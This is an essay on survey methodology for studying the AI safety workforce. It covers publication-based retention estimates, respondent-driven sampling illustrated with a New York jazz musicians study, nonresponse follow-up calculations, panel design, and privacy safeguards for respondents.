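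Pauses in publishing cause an error in the other direction. If a scientist published nothing for five years from 2008 and then started again, the later papers show that the person never left. A scientist who began the same pause in 2019 counts as a leaver, because the data end before the next paper appears. In the 2000 cohort, the share of remaining scientists who stopped each year was down to 4.5% in year 12 but rose to 7.2% in year 19, the last year counted. Some of that rise may be real, but some probably comes from pauses that hadn't ended.

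Kwiek and Szymula found that only 1–3% of people typically published as rarely as every fourth year. This suggests that the error is small, although someone who normally publishes every year can still take one long break. The gap between the cohorts at nine years is the least certain, because the later cohort's ninth year was 2019. The gap at five years is more reliable because it leaves seven more years in which a paper could have appeared.

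### When the work continues unpublished

Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that a scientist who stops publishing may still be teaching or doing research for a company. This makes their figures less exact in most sciences, but it could make such figures badly wrong in AI safety, because much of the work takes place inside companies that keep some of it secret.

Suppose 100 people publish their first paper on AI safety in the same year. Five years later, 40 are still publishing, 30 do safety work at companies and no longer publish, and 30 have left the field. A researcher who counted everyone who had stopped publishing as having left would get 60%, twice the true figure. If companies mainly hire the people with the best papers, the most successful researchers would also appear more likely to leave.

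Publications can also make someone who has left the field seem to have stayed. A paper may come out a year or more after its author finished the work and left. Someone who moves from safety to ordinary machine-learning research may keep publishing for decades, so anyone using publications to track careers would have to check each paper's subject as well as its date. The subject can be hard to judge, since some safety papers never use the words "AI safety".

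A first paper is still a useful record of entry into the field for academics and for fellows who publish their projects. Scopus would miss many of them because it mainly covers journals and conferences, and people in AI safety also publish on web forums. Including forum posts would add more beginners, but also people who wrote one post as a hobby.

A study can use a person's first paper to mark entry into the field without using their last paper to mark departure. A researcher could take everyone who first published on AI safety in 2021 and find out what they do now from public profiles or by asking them. This would correctly classify many people whose company work is secret, since people can usually name their employer even if they can't discuss their research.

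A sample drawn from publication records would miss people who never published. An engineer who moves from an ordinary software job to a company's safety team may have no fellowship, grant or paper, so the only record of their entry is in the company's personnel files. An independent researcher who lives on savings and shares work only with friends may leave no record at all. To find such people, survey designers need methods made for occupations with no record of who enters them.

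## Jazz musicians and sampling without a list

Jazz is such an occupation. Nobody needs a licence or a degree to play it, and the sociologist Timothy Dowd points out that jazz musicians have less stable and predictable work than orchestra players. In 2000 the National Endowment for the Arts, an American government agency, commissioned a study of jazz musicians in New York, San Francisco, New Orleans and Detroit. Joan Jeffri of Columbia University directed it with help from Douglas Heckathorn, a Cornell sociologist who had invented a method for finding people who inject drugs.

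The US census doesn't separate jazz musicians from other musicians. In a survey of the general public, the researchers would have had to contact more than 550 New Yorkers to find one jazz musician. Surveys like this traditionally sample from a union, and the team surveyed 1,963 jazz musicians who belonged to the American Federation of Musicians. But it also recruited 733 people, union members or not, through other jazz musicians.

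Jeffri (2003), in *Changing the Beat*, compared the two samples, leaving out Detroit because it had too few interviews:

| | Union sample | Recruited by other musicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52 | 43 |
| Worked full time in music | 85% | 55% |
| Earned $40,000 or less as a musician | 62% | 91% |
| Said they were nationally recognised | 62% | 19% |

Someone who surveyed only union members would have described a much older and more secure workforce. The real gap between members and non-members is probably larger than the table shows, because about 30% of the second sample also belonged to the union.

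A union list, like the staff list of an AI safety organisation, is more likely to include established people. In New York, none of the respondents under 25 belonged to the union, compared with 67% of those over 65. Union lists also omit former members, who made up about a fifth of the non-members in the second sample.

However, the study was open only to people who were playing jazz, which excluded those who had given it up, and 92% of the participants recruited by other musicians had played for money in the past year. A similar study of AI safety researchers would find people who had left the field only if they were also eligible.

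### Recruiting through the musicians

Heckathorn's method, respondent-driven sampling, starts with a few people and relies on them to recruit the rest. The third volume of Jeffri's *Changing the Beat* describes how it worked. In each city, a coordinator chose six to eight well-connected jazz musicians, called seeds, and interviewed them in person. Each seed then received four coupons to give to other jazz musicians. Recruits who came for an interview got four coupons of their own, and the sample grew in waves. The largest chain in New York began with a bass player who lived near Times Square. It spanned 55 miles by the third wave and had brought in more than 100 people by the tenth.

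Musicians earned $10 for the interview and $15 for each recruit who turned up, up to $70. The limit of four recruitment coupons per musician stopped popular musicians from filling the sample with their friends. It also made the recruitment chains longer, because the team needed more waves to reach the same number of people. One coupon in four was reserved for women because the team feared that too few would take part.

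Each coupon was unique, so the researchers could trace who had recruited whom without asking anyone to name a colleague. This would be useful in AI safety, where a former employee might pass a code to a friend but refuse to give a stranger the friend's name. The method also keeps out people who merely saw a link, unlike an open call on a forum, provided nobody posts their code.

The payments worked less well. Some New York musicians complained that they should have received the union's minimum rate, and some in San Francisco gave the money back. Fifteen dollars would mean even less to most software engineers, so people in AI safety would probably take part mainly as a favour to whoever asked them. Someone recruited by their manager or funder could feel pressured to agree.

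The team wanted 300 interviews in each city. It reached that target in San Francisco and came close in New York with 264, but completed only 110 in New Orleans and 59 in Detroit.

### Weighting by contacts

The interviewers also asked how many other jazz musicians each person knew. The average was 224 in New York and 66 in San Francisco. Researchers need these counts because participants pass coupons to people they know, so people with many contacts have more chances to receive one.

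Samples of this kind grow by referral from a few hand-picked people, called seeds, and many statisticians had dismissed them for that reason. In *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Salganik and Heckathorn (2004) showed that the influence of the seeds fades if a path of acquaintances connects everyone in the population, acquaintance is mutual, and people recruit at random from those they know. After enough waves, a person's chance of recruitment is then proportional to their number of contacts, whoever the seeds were.

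Someone with 20 contacts is therefore four times as likely to enter the sample as someone with five, and should count for a quarter as much. Volz and Heckathorn introduced the usual formula in *Probability based estimation theory for respondent driven sampling* (2008):

share of a group = (sum of 1/contacts over its members) / (sum of 1/contacts over everyone in the sample)

Suppose a sample contains 40 stayers who each know 20 eligible people and 20 leavers who each know five. Leavers are 20 of the 60 respondents, or 33%. If each respondent is weighted by one divided by the number of eligible people they know, the weights add up to 40/20 = 2 for the stayers and 20/5 = 4 for the leavers, so the weighted share of leavers is 4/6, or 67%.

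The result depends heavily on how many contacts the leavers report:

| Contacts reported by each leaver | Weighted share of leavers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |

If just two of the 20 leavers say they know one eligible person instead of five, the weighted share rises from 67% to 74%. Small changes in the question's wording could easily cause this, because a leaver might count only the people they still talk to or everyone whose name they remember.

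The jazz study used an older formula that also takes account of who recruited whom. In New York, union members knew an average of 298 jazz musicians, and 51.2% of their recruits were non-members. This suggests that each member knew about 153 non-members. Non-members knew 175 jazz musicians on average, and 25.2% of their recruits were members, so each non-member knew about 44 members. Every acquaintance between a member and a non-member has one person on each side, so the two totals must be equal:

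members × 153 = non-members × 44

There must therefore be 153 non-members for every 44 members, which makes the union's share about 22%.

Salganik and Heckathorn's estimates for San Francisco show how much the weighting can change:

| San Francisco jazz musicians | Union sample | Recruited by musicians, unweighted | Recruited by musicians, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union members | 100% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
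| Women | 21.9% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Had their music broadcast | 81.6% | 48.7% | 31.4% |
| Performed only solo | 15.0% | 9.2% | 21.0% |

Soloists knew fewer musicians, so weighting more than doubled their share. The union sample overstated the proportion of women in San Francisco by about 11 percentage points and understated it in New York by about 8. Because the bias differed between the cities, a single correction could not have fixed the union figures for both.

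But the weighted figures are also uncertain. Jeffri's third volume estimates that 42% of jazz musicians were women, while Salganik and Heckathorn estimate 24% from nearly the same New York interviews. Different corrections for the women-only coupons may explain part of the difference. Estimates of the union's share of jazz musicians in San Francisco range from 4% to 8%. The study used the higher figure to estimate by capture-recapture that the city had 18,733 jazz musicians, and the lower one would have given about 37,700.

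### How accurate the estimates are

Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, tested the method on 85 social networks that earlier researchers had mapped. One covered 4,430 people in Colorado Springs at high risk of HIV, and the others covered American schools. They simulated 10,000 samples of 500 people from each network and compared the estimates with the true figures. The simulated participants always accepted an invitation, recruited at random from their contacts, and reported their number of contacts correctly.

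The estimates were right on average, but individual samples were often far off. The variance of the estimates was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection. People tend to recruit others like themselves, so each extra interview in a chain adds less new information. For a figure near 50%, a simple random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 points. With five to ten times the variance, the margin is 10 to 14 points.

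The usual calculations also made the estimates look more precise than they were. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but for a typical characteristic it did so only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) also found that the standard methods understated the variance "massively".

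In most of Goel and Salganik's tests, weighting hardly improved the estimates, because the characteristics they measured had little to do with how many people someone knew. Weighting helped much more with drug dealing, sex work and unemployment in Colorado Springs, because these were more closely linked to the number of contacts. Leaving AI safety is probably also closely linked to how many contacts someone has, since people who leave a field usually lose contacts there. Ignoring the weights could therefore cause a large error, and so could inaccurate reports of the number of contacts.

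Real participants behave differently from simulated ones. In the New York jazz study, women recruited over 60% more people each than men did. If women also tend to recruit women, the sample will contain too many women. Heckathorn later used the 264 New York interviews to develop a formula that corrects for such differences in recruitment.

*Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling* (McCreesh, Frost and colleagues, 2012) tested the method in rural Uganda on a population of 2,402 male heads of household for whom the researchers already had records. They recruited 927 of these men through one another. The sample was broadly representative, but it had too few younger and better-off men. Weighting did not reduce this bias, and the paper left open whether a survey could collect the information needed to reduce it. The men were well connected and had no reason to hide, so the method might do worse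 with people who have left a field on bad terms.

Part of the problem may have been that the survey reached 39% of the population. The theory behind the weights assumes that someone can be recruited more than once. That assumption makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the population, but in a larger sample, the people with many contacts start to run out, and weighting overcorrects. Suppose the 40 stayers and 20 leavers in the example were the entire population. The true share of leavers would be 33%, but the weighted estimate would be 67%.

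To estimate a proportion near one half to within 5 percentage points, a simple random sample needs about 385 people, so respondent-driven sampling would need roughly 1,900 to 3,800. Stephen McAleese counted only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety. Including people who have left the field would make the population larger. A survey that reached most of a small population would also be more precise than this calculation implies, but it would need different weights.

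Later work has improved the calculations. The tree bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the recruitment chains, which preserves the resemblance between recruiters and recruits. *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling* (Green, McCormick and Raftery, 2020) proves that its results approach the correct answer as the sample grows, when everyone recruits the same number of people. *Simple estimators for network sampling* (Thompson) proposes simulating recruitment on the network found by the survey to see how often each person is included, then using those frequencies in the weights instead of the reported number of contacts. Neither method can add people whom nobody in the sample could have recruited.

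### When leavers have lost touch with stayers

Someone who leaves AI safety for a bank may keep in touch with a few former colleagues for a year and then with none. If no eligible person can pass them a coupon, they can't enter the sample, and weighting can't correct for their absence. Suppose there are 600 stayers and 400 leavers, and half of the leavers have lost contact with everyone else in the group. Even a survey that reached everyone still in contact would find 200 leavers among 800 people, or 25%, when the true share is 40%.

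Detroit produced just 59 interviews, partly because its network of jazz musicians was fragmented. The musicians fell into four groups that had little to do with one another: old-timers, established artists, women and young newcomers. They often failed to pass on coupons, especially to people in other groups. Delays had also used up much of the local budget before the study began, musicians lived far apart, and some cancelled appointments up to five times.

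A few links between stayers and leavers are enough to connect the network in theory, but the seeds can then influence the sample for many waves. Suppose stayers give 3% of their coupons to leavers, and leavers give 12% of theirs to stayers. If everyone recruits equally, the share of leavers in each wave approaches 20%, because at that point equal numbers of coupons cross in each direction. After t waves, it is

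20% + (share of leavers among the seeds − 20%) × 0.85ᵗ

Leavers make up about 10% of the fourth wave if all the seeds are stayers, and 62% if all the seeds are leavers. By the tenth wave, the figures are 16% and 36%. Jeffri reported that four waves were usually enough to reach deep into a community, but in this case the result after four waves would still depend largely on which seeds the researchers chose.

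Researchers should therefore start some chains from known leavers, whom they can find through old staff pages and fellowship lists. The survey is then more likely to reach groups of leavers who keep in touch with one another but not with the field. Researchers can also check whether chains that began with leavers and chains that began with stayers end up with similar proportions of leavers. If they don't, the survey has not run for enough waves or the network has a gap. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* describes similar checks, including plots of how estimates change as the sample grows.

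Starting with a few leavers would probably not be enough. Jazz musicians with few contacts seldom knew one another and mostly knew musicians with more contacts. If leavers are similar, a referral chain that starts with one will soon return to people still in the field. Seeds chosen from people who resigned publicly could also lead mainly to people with the same complaints.

Another remedy is to ask leavers how many people in the field they knew when they left and how many they know now. The difference shows how quickly leavers lose contact, and so how many the survey is likely to miss. But the earlier number is the wrong one for weighting if people now pass coupons only to those they are still in touch with. If the leavers in the example had 20 contacts each when they left and have five today, using the earlier number would reduce their estimated share from 67% to 33%.

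Researchers could instead ask participants to pass coupons to people they worked with on AI safety in 2024, for example, whether or not they have spoken since. Someone who has left the field would still count as a 2024 colleague. Researchers would then need to base the weights on each participant's number of 2024 colleagues. Participants would still need a way to contact those colleagues, and people who left after a few months might have had very few of them.

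### Estimating the number of leavers from people who knew them

Network scale-up can estimate how many people have left the field without finding most of them. Researchers ask people how many members of a hidden group they know. If the average person knows 300 people, and three of them belong to the group, the group makes up about 1% of the population. In work published in 1998, Killworth and colleagues used this method to estimate how many Americans had HIV, had been raped or were homeless.

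In AI safety, a survey of stayers could ask how many other stayers and how many leavers each person knows. Suppose there are 1,000 stayers, who on average know 40 other stayers and 10 leavers. If people are as likely to know any given leaver as any given stayer, the number of leavers is

1,000 × 10/40 = 250

That will be too low if leavers have lost contacts, because each one then appears in fewer people's answers. The researcher can correct for this by asking some leavers how many stayers they know. Each acquaintance between a stayer and a leaver again has one person on each side. If leavers know 20 stayers on average, then

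leavers × 20 = 1,000 × 10

and there are 500 leavers, twice the first estimate. The total of 1,000 stayers may be wrong too, but the ratio of one leaver to every two stayers does not depend on it.

The average of 20 stayers known per leaver is hard to measure because the leavers researchers can find probably have more contacts than the rest. If those they interview know 30 stayers on average, the estimate falls to 333. Respondent-driven sampling partly corrects for this by dividing the number of leavers interviewed by the sum of 1/contacts. For two leavers who know 10 and 40 people, this gives 2/(1/10 + 1/40), or 16, instead of the ordinary average of 25. The method still misses leavers with no remaining contacts.

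Stayers may also not realise that an acquaintance has left the field. If they know about only eight of the 10 departures among their acquaintances, the estimate falls from 500 to 400. The survey therefore has to define both "knowing" someone and leaving the field.

Network scale-up adds only a couple of questions to a survey of current staff, and nobody has to name a former colleague. With a good estimate of how many people have left, a researcher can calculate p, the share of entrants still in the field, in the formula for the error in a survey of stayers. But the formula also includes L, the average answer leavers would give, and finding L requires asking leavers.

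## How to design a workforce study of AI safety

A study that asks leavers as well as stayers has to start from its questions, because each one concerns different people:

| Question | Target population |
|---|---|
| What do AI safety researchers think? | Everyone doing the work on the survey date |
| How long do people stay? | Entry cohorts, including everyone who has left |
| Why do people leave? | Recent leavers, with stayers for comparison |
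| Who gets in, and what do the others do instead? | Applicants, both accepted and rejected |

A team that only wants to know what current researchers think needs a good staff list and a single survey. To answer the other questions, it could list everyone who has worked on AI safety at any time since January 2022, draw a random sample, and follow those people for several years, whatever they do next. It would also ask a smaller sample of fellowship applicants the same questions about their jobs.

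### Defining the field by tasks

The team first has to decide who counts as working on AI safety. Cybersecurity has the same problem because many people do security work under other job titles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this with the NICE Framework, which divides cybersecurity into "work roles", each made up of tasks. NIST's *Occupations, Jobs, and Work Roles* explains that a job can include several roles or only part of one, and that software engineers, coders and application developers may all share the role of secure software development. NIST counts both people who mainly do cybersecurity and people who need some cybersecurity knowledge for other work.

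A study of AI safety could list about fifteen tasks, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, studying how models work internally, drafting rules for AI developers, and managing people who do this work. Respondents would report how many hours they had spent on each task in the past three months. Anyone who spent at least half their working time on the listed tasks would count as working in the field, and would count as having left only after falling below half for six months in a row. A researcher with a four-month gap between grants would therefore still count as working in the field.

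These thresholds are arbitrary, and some readers will prefer others. Because the study records hours instead of asking people whether they "work in AI safety", researchers can also publish the results for a threshold of one-fifth. They can recalculate the results without disputed tasks, such as protecting models from theft, and count the workforce in full-time equivalents.

The list of tasks will have to change as the field does. The NICE Program Office numbers the versions of its catalogue, and NIST's *Change Logs* give the date and contents of each. In March 2025 NIST removed two categories, Cyberspace Effects and Cyberspace Intelligence, which remain in a Defense Department catalogue. In April 2026 it added a role for managing supply chain risks. Someone who counted the cybersecurity workforce before and after March 2025, using the current version each time, could have found that it shrank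 even if nobody had changed jobs.

Whenever the study's definition of AI safety changes, the team should classify people under both the old and the new definition. Suppose the field has 1,000 people in 2027 under the old definition and 1,150 under a new one that includes model security. A year later, the figures are 1,100 and 1,320. The field grew by 10% under the old definition and 15% under the new one, but someone who compared the old figure for 2027 with the new one for 2028 would report 32% growth.

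Even well-funded surveys have breaks of this kind. Before 2010, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics left people living abroad out of its survey of doctorate holders. It included only some of them in 2010 and 2013, and has included all of them since 2015. It advises caution about any trend that crosses those dates.

### Merging the lists

No single list contains everyone who has worked on AI safety, so the team would combine several:

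- **Fellowship records** name everyone who started a programme, as well as the applicants it rejected.
- **Grant records** add independent researchers.
- **Staff pages**, both current and archived, add people whom organisations hired directly, including those who have since left.
- **Safety papers** add academics who never worked for a safety organisation.

The team should sample researchers directly rather than through their employers. Herbert Smith's *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (2009) describes a study of American nurses conducted during a political dispute over staffing. The researchers wrote to nurses directly and asked where they worked, because they feared that if they chose hospitals first and then surveyed nurses inside them, hospitals with something to hide would refuse. An AI company that won't share a staff list likewise can't stop its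 researchers from answering a survey, provided the team can find them some other way.

Many people will be on more than one list. The team can match entries by email address, online profile and name, and have a person check the doubtful pairs. If the team leaves in two entries for the same person, that person is about twice as likely to be drawn as anyone else, and if it merges two people with the same name, one of them is lost from the list. Keeping old email addresses and former surnames helps with later matches.

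If the team can merge all its lists into one before drawing the sample, it needs no special weights for overlap. It can't do this if, for example, a fellowship will only draw its own sample and forward the invitations. *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world* (Lohr, 2021) describes two ways to handle people who are on more than one list. In a screening design, the team interviews them through only one list and drops them from the others. In an overlap design, it interviews them whichever list they are sampled from and reduces their weight.

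Suppose a fellowship draws one in four of its alumni, and the team separately draws one in ten people from staff pages. An alumnus normally counts as 4 people and someone from a staff page as 10. A person on both lists has two chances of selection, so their expected contribution would be

0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 10 = 2

and the survey would count such people twice on average. The simplest correction is to divide each weight by the number of lists the person is on, giving 2 and 5 here:

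0.25 × 2 + 0.10 × 5 = 1

Another option is to count the person as 1/(0.25 + 0.10), or 2.86, each time the team selects them from either list. That usually makes the weights less uneven, but the team must know the person's chance of selection on every list, including those they weren't selected from. To divide by the number of lists, the team only needs to know how many lists the person is on, which it can ask in the questionnaire. *multiframe*, a free tool for the statistics program R, handles samples from several lists.

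Extra lists add work and can introduce matching errors. Lohr quotes the statistician Joseph Waksberg, whose instinct was to avoid a more complex scheme unless it had "a reasonably good pay-off". Waksberg helped design a 1997 survey of American families that reached most of them by telephone and used home visits to find those without telephones. Only 1,488 of the 44,461 households came from the visits, but including them raised the estimated share of children in low-income households by 3.6 percentage points. A list of former grant recipients might add few names to a study of AI safety and still change the estimated retention rate, if many of those people had left the field.

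The lists will miss some people, particularly company staff who never publish. Participants could pass invitations to colleagues, as the jazz musicians did, but the team should report the colleagues' answers separately unless it can estimate how likely each colleague was to be invited.

### Following up people who don't answer

Suppose the merged list has 1,600 names. The team draws 400 at random, and 240 of them answer. For an estimate near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. This margin doesn't include nonresponse bias, which could be much larger.

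Suppose 15% of the 240 have left the field. The team could report 15% and stop there, or it could choose 40 of the 160 silent people at random and try very hard to reach them. Two American statisticians proposed this in 1946, in an article that appeared again as Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. If all 40 answer and 45% of them have left, each of them stands for four silent people, and the combined estimate is

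(240 × 15% + 160 × 45%) / 400 = (36 + 72) / 400 = 27%

The first figure was therefore 12 points too low, although its margin of error was only about 4.5 points. Inviting all 1,600 people would not have corrected this error. If they had responded in the same way, 960 would have answered, and the survey would still have found that 15% had left, with a margin of only about 2 points.

The 27% has a margin of its own. Write n for the number drawn (400), n₁ for those who answered at first (240), n₀ for the silent (160) and m for the number followed up (40). For a share, the variance within a group is the share multiplied by one minus the share, so s₁² is 0.15 × 0.85 and s₂² is 0.45 × 0.55. D is the difference between the two shares, 0.30. Then

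variance = n₁s₁²/n² + n₀²s₂²/(n²m) + n₀n₁D²/n³ = 0.00019 + 0.00099 + 0.00005 = 0.00123

(Herbert Smith's paper has n² in the last term, which is a misprint.) The square root is 3.5 points, and 1.96 times that gives a margin of about 7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 people in the follow-up, because each of them counts for four. Following up more people reduces it:

| Silent people followed up | Margin of error |
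|---|---|
| 40 | 6.9 points |
| 80 | 5.3 points |
| 160 | 4.4 points |

The team has to choose the 40 at random. If it follows up with whoever seems easiest to reach, it will mostly find people like those who have already answered. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, a study of business surveys, makes a related argument for random follow-up, which is that small firms otherwise decide for themselves whether to be in the data.

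### When some of the 40 stay silent

The calculation assumed that everyone in the follow-up answered. In Herbert Smith's study of nurses, only 27% of those in California and 39% in Pennsylvania answered the first questionnaire. The researchers then chose 1,300 of those who hadn't at random, offered them money and, most importantly, sent them a much shorter questionnaire. In this follow-up, 91% answered.

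Other surveys have had lower response rates to their follow-ups. Tom Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, reports that only about 40% answered in two large American surveys, one of sexual behaviour in Chicago and one of family life across the country. Some people never answer, however hard researchers try. Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, calls them the "hard core" and proposes estimates for surveys that include them.

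The team can work out how much the remaining silence matters by assuming first that none of the people still silent have left the field and then that all of them have:

| Answers from the 40 | Of whom have left | Possible share of leavers among all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | Not known | 9% to 49% |
| 16 | 7 | 16% to 40% |
| 36 | 16 | 25% to 29% |
| 40 | 18 | 27% |

These ranges don't include the margin of error. They show why 36 answers from 40 people chosen at random are more useful than 36 answers from the first people to reply to another reminder. If only 16 of the 40 answer, the follow-up still narrows the range, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is closer to one in six or two in five.

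Follow-up answers should have the same weight in the response rate. If 36 people answer the follow-up, the rate is (240 + 4 × 36)/400, or 96%, and if 16 answer, it is 76%.

If the team only needed the retention rate, it could look up the jobs of all 160 nonrespondents. But this wouldn't show why someone left or what they think, and profiles go out of date. To measure how reliable the profiles are, the team can also look up the 240 respondents and check how often their profiles agree with their answers.

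The follow-up may also find little bias on some questions. In California, 6% of the nurses who first answered were men, compared with about 11% in the follow-up, but the two groups gave their hospitals identical average ratings. In Pennsylvania, nurses in the follow-up were slightly more burned out than those who first answered (3.37 compared with 3.24 on a seven-point scale), but in California the two groups did not differ. Differences in age or sex between respondents and nonrespondents are therefore a poor guide to whether their opinions differ.

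On questions without bias, the follow-up only makes estimates less precise, and Smith found that it roughly quadrupled the total error for the hospital ratings. But the researchers couldn't have known this in advance. A sensible compromise is to publish both the combined and the uncorrected estimates for every question.

### Modelling the silent people instead

Some researchers prefer to correct for nonresponse with a statistical model. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known method in the 1970s. Labour economists wanted to estimate the wages people could earn, but they could observe wages only for people who had jobs, and those who chose not to work might have earned less.

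Heckman's correction uses one equation to predict who will be observed and another to predict the outcome. In a survey, the first predicts who answers and the second predicts their answers. The method allows for unmeasured traits that affect both, such as a general anxiety about AI that makes people readier to take part and also raises their estimates of the risk. In the simplest case,

average among respondents = average among everyone invited + c × λ

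where c measures how strongly the unmeasured reasons for answering are linked to the answers themselves. λ depends only on the response rate. It is the height of the standard bell curve, at the point that has the response rate as the area to its left, divided by that rate. It is 0.97 when 40% answer, 0.50 when 70% answer, and zero when everyone does.

To estimate c, researchers need something that changes whether people answer but has no effect on what they think. Employer won't do, since people at an AI company may be both less willing to answer and less worried. A payment set at random is much better. Suppose the team offers $20 to half of its 400 people and $100 to the rest. In the $20 group, 40% answer and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% on average. In the $100 group, 70% answer and put it at 27%. Then

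30 = average + 0.97c and 27 = average + 0.50c

which gives a c of about 6.4 and an average of about 24% for everyone invited.

That figure is very uncertain because the calculation extrapolates from a small difference between two groups of respondents to people who never responded. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the true average could easily be 14% or 34%. Following up with a random sample of 40 nonrespondents, as in the main design, would give a margin of about 4 points on the same question.

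The correction also assumes that the unmeasured factors affecting whether people respond and what they answer jointly follow a bell curve. This may not hold, since estimates of AI risk can cluster near both ends of the scale, and nobody can check the distribution among people who never responded. Without something like the random payment, the correction depends almost entirely on this assumption. It also can't add people missing from the sampling list.

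The team could still use this idea as an inexpensive check by randomly varying the number of reminders instead of the payment, since people in a small field would soon discover that colleagues had received five times as much for the same survey. If the averages change as the response rate rises, the follow-up is especially important. Stable averages would be mildly reassuring.

### Following the same people for years

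A single survey with a good follow-up can estimate how many people have left. To learn what happened before they left, the team has to survey them while they still work in the field. A panel would record researchers' burnout, contracts and opinions of their managers in 2027, then compare those who left in 2028 with those who stayed. The leavers' answers about 2027 would not depend on hindsight or on whether they needed a reference.

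The alternative is to draw a fresh sample every year, which spreads the work of responding among more people. The advantage is limited in a field this small. If each sample includes one person in four, 68% of people will receive at least one invitation within four years, and the team still won't be able to follow most of them from year to year.

Each year, the team should update its lists and add a sample of the new names to the panel. It should sample newcomers at a higher rate than the original members, because many departures may happen in the first year. If it draws one newcomer in two, each counts as 2 people, compared with 4 for each original member. Fellowship and grant records also list people who entered and left between two updates, so the panel can include very short careers. Someone who had already been in the field for years when the team found them should count towards retention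 only from the date they were found, as in survival analysis.

The panel keeps following people who leave the field, partly because some return. Suppose that three years after entering, 70 of 100 people have never left, 10 have left and come back, and 20 are working elsewhere. Retention is 80%, but 30% of entrants have left at some point. A study that stopped contacting people when they left would estimate retention at 70% and couldn't tell career breaks from permanent departures.

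### How often to ask

A yearly survey would miss much of what happens in a field of three-month fellowships. But frequent questionnaires annoy people, and survey methodologists disagree about how frequent is too frequent. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026) describes one comparison in which surveys with more frequent interviews lost more people. But in a recent app-based survey it also covers, people who got a short questionnaire every two weeks kept answering at a higher rate than people who got the full one every four weeks.

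The length and difficulty of each questionnaire may therefore matter as much as how often the survey is sent. In another study that Wagner and colleagues describe, 72% of people who felt no burden at the end of the first interview responded in the second round, compared with 52% of those who felt somewhat or very burdened. The gap was still 19 points in the fourth round.

A study of the AI safety workforce could reasonably use a 20-minute survey once a year and a one-minute check every three months. The check would show people their last recorded job and ask whether anything had changed. The doctorate survey also reuses earlier answers to save people time. Anyone who reported leaving a job would get five more questions about why, and the team would ask about the reasons again a year later, when the person might be freer to criticise a former employer.

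Some experts accept far more frequent requests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts about AI every month. But people who agree to do that probably enjoy forecasting, and a workforce study also has to keep people who have lost interest in AI safety.

### Keeping track of panel members

Wagner and colleagues divide the people a study loses into those the team can't find, those whose attention it can't get, and those it reaches who decline to take part.

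Losing contact with participants is the most dangerous kind of dropout in AI safety, because a study that relied on work email addresses would lose the people who left their jobs. The team should ask everyone at the start for a personal address and the name of a friend or relative who would know how to reach them. In the Health and Retirement Study, an American panel of older people, the 2022 response rate was 28 percentage points higher among those who had named such a contact than among those who hadn't. Much of that gap may exist because cooperative people are more willing to name someone, but the question takes little time to ask.

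Someone who misses one round may still answer later ones. If each person has a 90% chance of answering each quarterly check, independently of the others, only 43% will answer all eight checks in two years. The team should therefore keep inviting people until they ask it to stop. Removing those who miss several rounds would save some effort, but it might exclude many of the leavers.

Methodologists also disagree about when to pay respondents. In one-off surveys, sending money with the invitation generally works better than promising it for a completed questionnaire. Wagner and colleagues found limited and mixed evidence on payment timing in panel surveys. One study found that paying in advance recruited more people, but that consistently paying afterwards was more cost-effective and kept more of the recruits in the panel.

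Paying respondents $50 after each yearly survey seems a sensible start. They should be able to take it as cash or give it to any charity, not just a safety one. Offering more to people who ignore the first invitation could teach a small community to wait for the larger payment. It would be better to offer nonrespondents a five-minute version or a phone call for the same $50.

### Privacy and who runs the study

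Removing names doesn't make people anonymous in a field this small. Perhaps only one person left a particular company's interpretability team in 2026 after two years there. Readers can also identify someone by combining separate results. Suppose a report shows that 4 of the 20 people at an organisation distrust its leaders, as do 3 of the 19 who have been there for more than a year. Anyone who knows the one newcomer can work out that this person distrusts the leaders.

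The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American survey researchers, has added rules on this problem to its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Members must not release information that could identify participants, including through the use of AI, without their permission, and must consider what readily available AI tools can do. For a survey of AI safety researchers, that probably means publishing no result based on fewer than ten people, reporting employers only in broad groups, and paraphrasing written comments, because software might match a respondent's writing style to their forum posts.

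AAPOR members also have to destroy identifying details once they no longer need them. A panel needs names for years, so the team should store them apart from the answers, limit access to two or three people, and set a date for deleting them. Fellowships and funders may share names only as far as their promises to applicants allow. Those that can't could forward the invitations.

An outside organisation should hold the names and collect the answers. Many people in AI safety hope for money or jobs from the same few funders and employers, and won't criticise them in a survey that those funders or employers run. The US government uses this arrangement for its doctorate survey, which NORC, a research organisation based in Chicago, has worked on for more than two decades (NORC, *Survey of Doctorate Recipients*). A university survey centre that receives no AI safety grants could run the AI safety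 survey and give whoever pays for it only the tables and a dataset without identifying details.

Contracts can still restrict what people tell an independent survey. Each question should offer "I'd rather not answer" without asking for a reason, because some former OpenAI staff signed agreements whose existence they couldn't acknowledge. An unusually high number of these answers from one company's former employees would itself be informative.

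### What the report has to disclose

AAPOR requires researchers to publish the following with their results:

- who paid for the study and who carried it out
- the exact questions, the dates and any payment
- the definition of the target population, the lists used, and any group those lists leave out
- whether the sample was random, and how many answers came from each list
- how the researchers calculated the weights
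- the margin of error, and whether it allows for the weighting
- what they used AI for and how they checked its work.

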